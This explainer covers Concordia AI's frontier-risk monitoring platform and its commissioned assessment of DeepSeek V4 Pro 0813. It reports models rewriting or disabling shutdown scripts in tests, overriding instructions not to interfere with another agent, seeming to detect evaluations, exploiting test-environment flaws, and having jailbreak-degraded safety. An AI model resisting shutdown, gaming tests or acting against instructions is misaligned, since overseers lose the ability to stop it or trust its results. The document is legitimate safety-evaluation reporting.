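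Such results soon go out of date. AI45Lab, which publishes the framework online, recommends re-evaluating models periodically and has since released an updated version, F1.5. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is built for repeated testing. It initially tracked 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Developers' own results are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests, and a one-off outside study cannot show a trend.

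The platform relies mainly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A model's Capability Score comes from benchmarks that measure what it can do, such as correcting a laboratory protocol or solving a hacking puzzle. Its Safety Score comes from benchmarks that measure how often it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or answers honestly. The Risk Index rises with the Capability Score and falls with the Safety Score, so a very capable model can have a low index if its safeguards are good.

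Concordia's 2025 results for cyberattacks show how quickly the capability side was changing:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Top score a year earlier | Top score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software vulnerabilities | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking competition puzzles | 25.0 | 40.0 |

A simplified calculation with these scores shows how the Risk Index can rise even when safeguards are no worse. Suppose the Capability Score is the plain average of the three benchmarks, and the Risk Index is that average multiplied by the percentage of safety points a model fails to earn. The average rises from 49.8 to 73.2. If the Safety Score is 80 in both years, the index rises by 47%, from 10.0 (49.8 × 20%) to 14.6 (73.2 × 20%). To keep the index at 10, the developer would have to raise the Safety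 Score to about 86. Concordia's own weights and formula may differ, and the top scores may belong to three different models.

### Results for 2025

In the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the highest Risk Index of any model had risen over the previous year in all four areas: by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This maximum covers every model released so far, so it can never fall, and one careless release can raise it even if most other models improve. It is more useful for judging what a determined attacker could obtain than how a typical lab behaves.

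The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax model families had early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk, followed by declines. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low in all four areas. Trends also varied within each country. The index for Grok, made by the American company xAI, rose sharply for loss of control, and the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biological risks.

The declines at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax probably reflect better safeguards, since newer models are rarely less capable than older ones. They are encouraging, but do not mean the models had become as safe as GPT or Claude. On StrongReject, a benchmark that tests resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

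Safeguards were also weak across the industry. Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, but only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful biology questions on one test, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On an honesty test, 30% of models scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control, because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities or plans. Honesty scores are indirect evidence of this risk, since a model could answer test questions honestly and still act against instructions during a long task.

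Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. They made up most of Concordia's Risk Pareto Frontier, the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. The frontier is a useful check on the Risk Index because it doesn't depend on how Concordia weighs capability against safety.

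Coverage of the six labs is uneven. The table compares Concordia's ten main findings for the third quarter of 2025 with its later assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813.

| Lab | Main findings, third quarter of 2025 | Assessment of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Not mentioned | GLM 5.3, as a comparison |
| DeepSeek | Early spike, then decline | V4 Pro 0813, the main subject |
| Alibaba | Early spike, then decline | Not included |
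| ByteDance | Not mentioned | Not included |
| Moonshot | Not mentioned | Kimi K3, as a comparison |
| MiniMax | Early spike, then decline | Not included |

The 2025 findings give the direction of the trend for three of the labs but no index for any of their models. Concordia may have tested the labs it left out.

### Why did the scores jump in 2026?

Concordia AI released its first-quarter report on 29 May 2026. Its headline was that misuse safeguards had improved while loss-of-control safety stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of harmful requests and teach a model to refuse them. Loss of control depends more on what an agent does in the middle of a long task, where there may be no harmful request to refuse. China's registration tests focus on content, which gives labs there another reason to work on refusals.

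Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference. In August, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Because the higher scores came with a new version of the platform, the increase does not reliably measure how much more dangerous the models had become.

Stronger models probably account for some of the increase, but its size suggests that the method changed too. On the three cyber benchmarks from 2025, the top scores already averaged 73, so even perfect scores would raise the average by only 37%. Weaker safeguards could push the index up much further, but Concordia had just found that safeguards against misuse were improving. Harder tests or a new scale would leave more room for a severalfold increase. Scoring the same models under both versions of the index would be the best way to separate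 these causes.

### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026 and commissioned Concordia to assess it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the platform's four original areas and a fifth, harmful manipulation. Of its 36 evaluations, 16 tested capabilities, 13 tested behaviour and seven tested resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared the results with those of the April version, V4 Pro 0424, and of GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

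DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas. This is reassuring about DeepSeek's model but not about Chinese models in general. The only open-weight models from other companies in the comparison were two other Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, so at least one of them appears to have been more capable in each area.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had estimated that the April version was about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate covers overall capabilities and an earlier model, but it is consistent with Concordia's finding. Eight months is a short delay if the capability is dangerous and anyone can download the model.

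Concordia AI was most concerned about misuse for cyberattacks and biological tasks. The model could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Le Monde Informatique adds that it struggled with long, complex operations that had many steps. A person who can plan the operation may therefore get more from the model than one who relies on it for the whole operation.

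In biology, the model beat human baselines on some benchmarks, which was no longer unusual because several models had passed expert baselines in 2025. It could also make certain laboratory tasks easier for people without the relevant knowledge. The results do not establish that it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The model also did well on tests of chemistry knowledge, but other models did better on difficult reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds.

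The new model was substantially safer than the April version. It was much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though it was still clearly behind the other models on this measure. It was also worse at covert manipulation, because its attempts were easier to spot. That makes it less dangerous for now, but more capable later models could lose this weakness, whereas a model that declines to manipulate people should stay safer.

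### Did the model resist being shut down?

Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813 had limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over a long period. But in tests without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts and so avoided being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails, the rate was 12%. These rates come from situations set up to test shutdown, so they don't show how often the model would resist in ordinary use.

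The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the shutdown results. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 80% of the unguarded runs showed signs of this awareness.

Suppose that in 100 runs, the model seemed aware of the test in 80 and tampered with the script in 40. Only 20 runs showed no sign of awareness, so at least 20 of the 40 cases of tampering must have happened when the model seemed aware. Its tampering rate in those 80 runs was therefore between 25% and 50%. In the other 20 runs, which are probably the best guide to ordinary use, the rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

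A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it treats the situation as a game in which nobody would really be affected.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found similar behaviour in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported on 28 October that the group ran 34 evaluations of the model. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

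The large drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, not to preserve itself for its own sake. Fangcun's researchers similarly wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". This is still a safety problem, because an operator may need to stop an agent that hasn't been told to cooperate. Explicit instructions also failed in another test, where the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it.

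The 39% and 40% figures come from different models and tests, so their similarity may be coincidental. Fangcun also found that its model often appeared to detect that it was being evaluated.

### How independent was the assessment?

DeepSeek paid for the assessment, and Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. According to Concordia, the two settled beforehand on a fee that would be the same whatever the tests found, and DeepSeek neither vetted the findings nor changed or blocked any of them. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment.

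These terms removed the most obvious ways for DeepSeek to influence the report, but Concordia still had an interest in winning more work from DeepSeek or from other labs that were watching. Tse, who runs Concordia, is one of the report's five authors. Concordia also points out that the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations to attend a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The selection took experience into account, but it does not establish that Concordia is independent.

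A better reason to trust the report is that Concordia published findings that embarrassed its client, and other groups reached compatible conclusions. Stan notes that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. Fangcun, which took no funding, free computing or private access from DeepSeek, also found that a DeepSeek model would disable shutdown software.

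Concordia tested the model only through an application programming interface (API), sending inputs and receiving outputs. Concordia presents this as part of its independence, since it did not rely on DeepSeek's help to interpret the model. But outputs alone do not show what happens inside a model, so it is hard to tell whether the model gave a good answer because it consistently behaves that way or only because it recognized the test.

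Concordia checked for other problems that could distort the scores. It looked for benchmark questions that might have leaked into the training data, and for refusals during capability tests, which can make a model appear less capable than it is. In the logs, it found that models had some tendency to search for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem as intended. It found few exact shortcuts, but judged that the tendency needed continued attention.

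### Why do guardrails help less with open weights?

When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks.

A full comparison needs both the loss and the gain for each area, because the two ranges don't show which loss goes with which gain. An area that lost 65 points and regained 18 would still be badly exposed, while one that lost 40 and regained 47 would have recovered completely.

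Concordia AI judged the model with guardrails on to be at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. That result applies to a business that uses a guarded API. Downloaded weights come without guardrails, so the unguarded results are more relevant to what an attacker could do, or to how safe the model is for a business that runs it without adding its own guardrails.

Further training can damage the model's built-in safeguards too, even when the user has no bad intentions. Researchers working on the update to the Shanghai framework found that contaminating 1% to 5% of the data could lead to dishonesty in other areas. Testing an unmodified model through an API does not measure how well its safety training would survive such changes.

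Another difficulty is that Concordia published its assessment more than three months after DeepSeek released the model. The findings can help users choose guardrails and help DeepSeek improve its next version, but they came too late for the copies already downloaded. Stan reports that Tencent, by contrast, worked with Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release. A lab that tests this early can still fix a problem or delay the launch.
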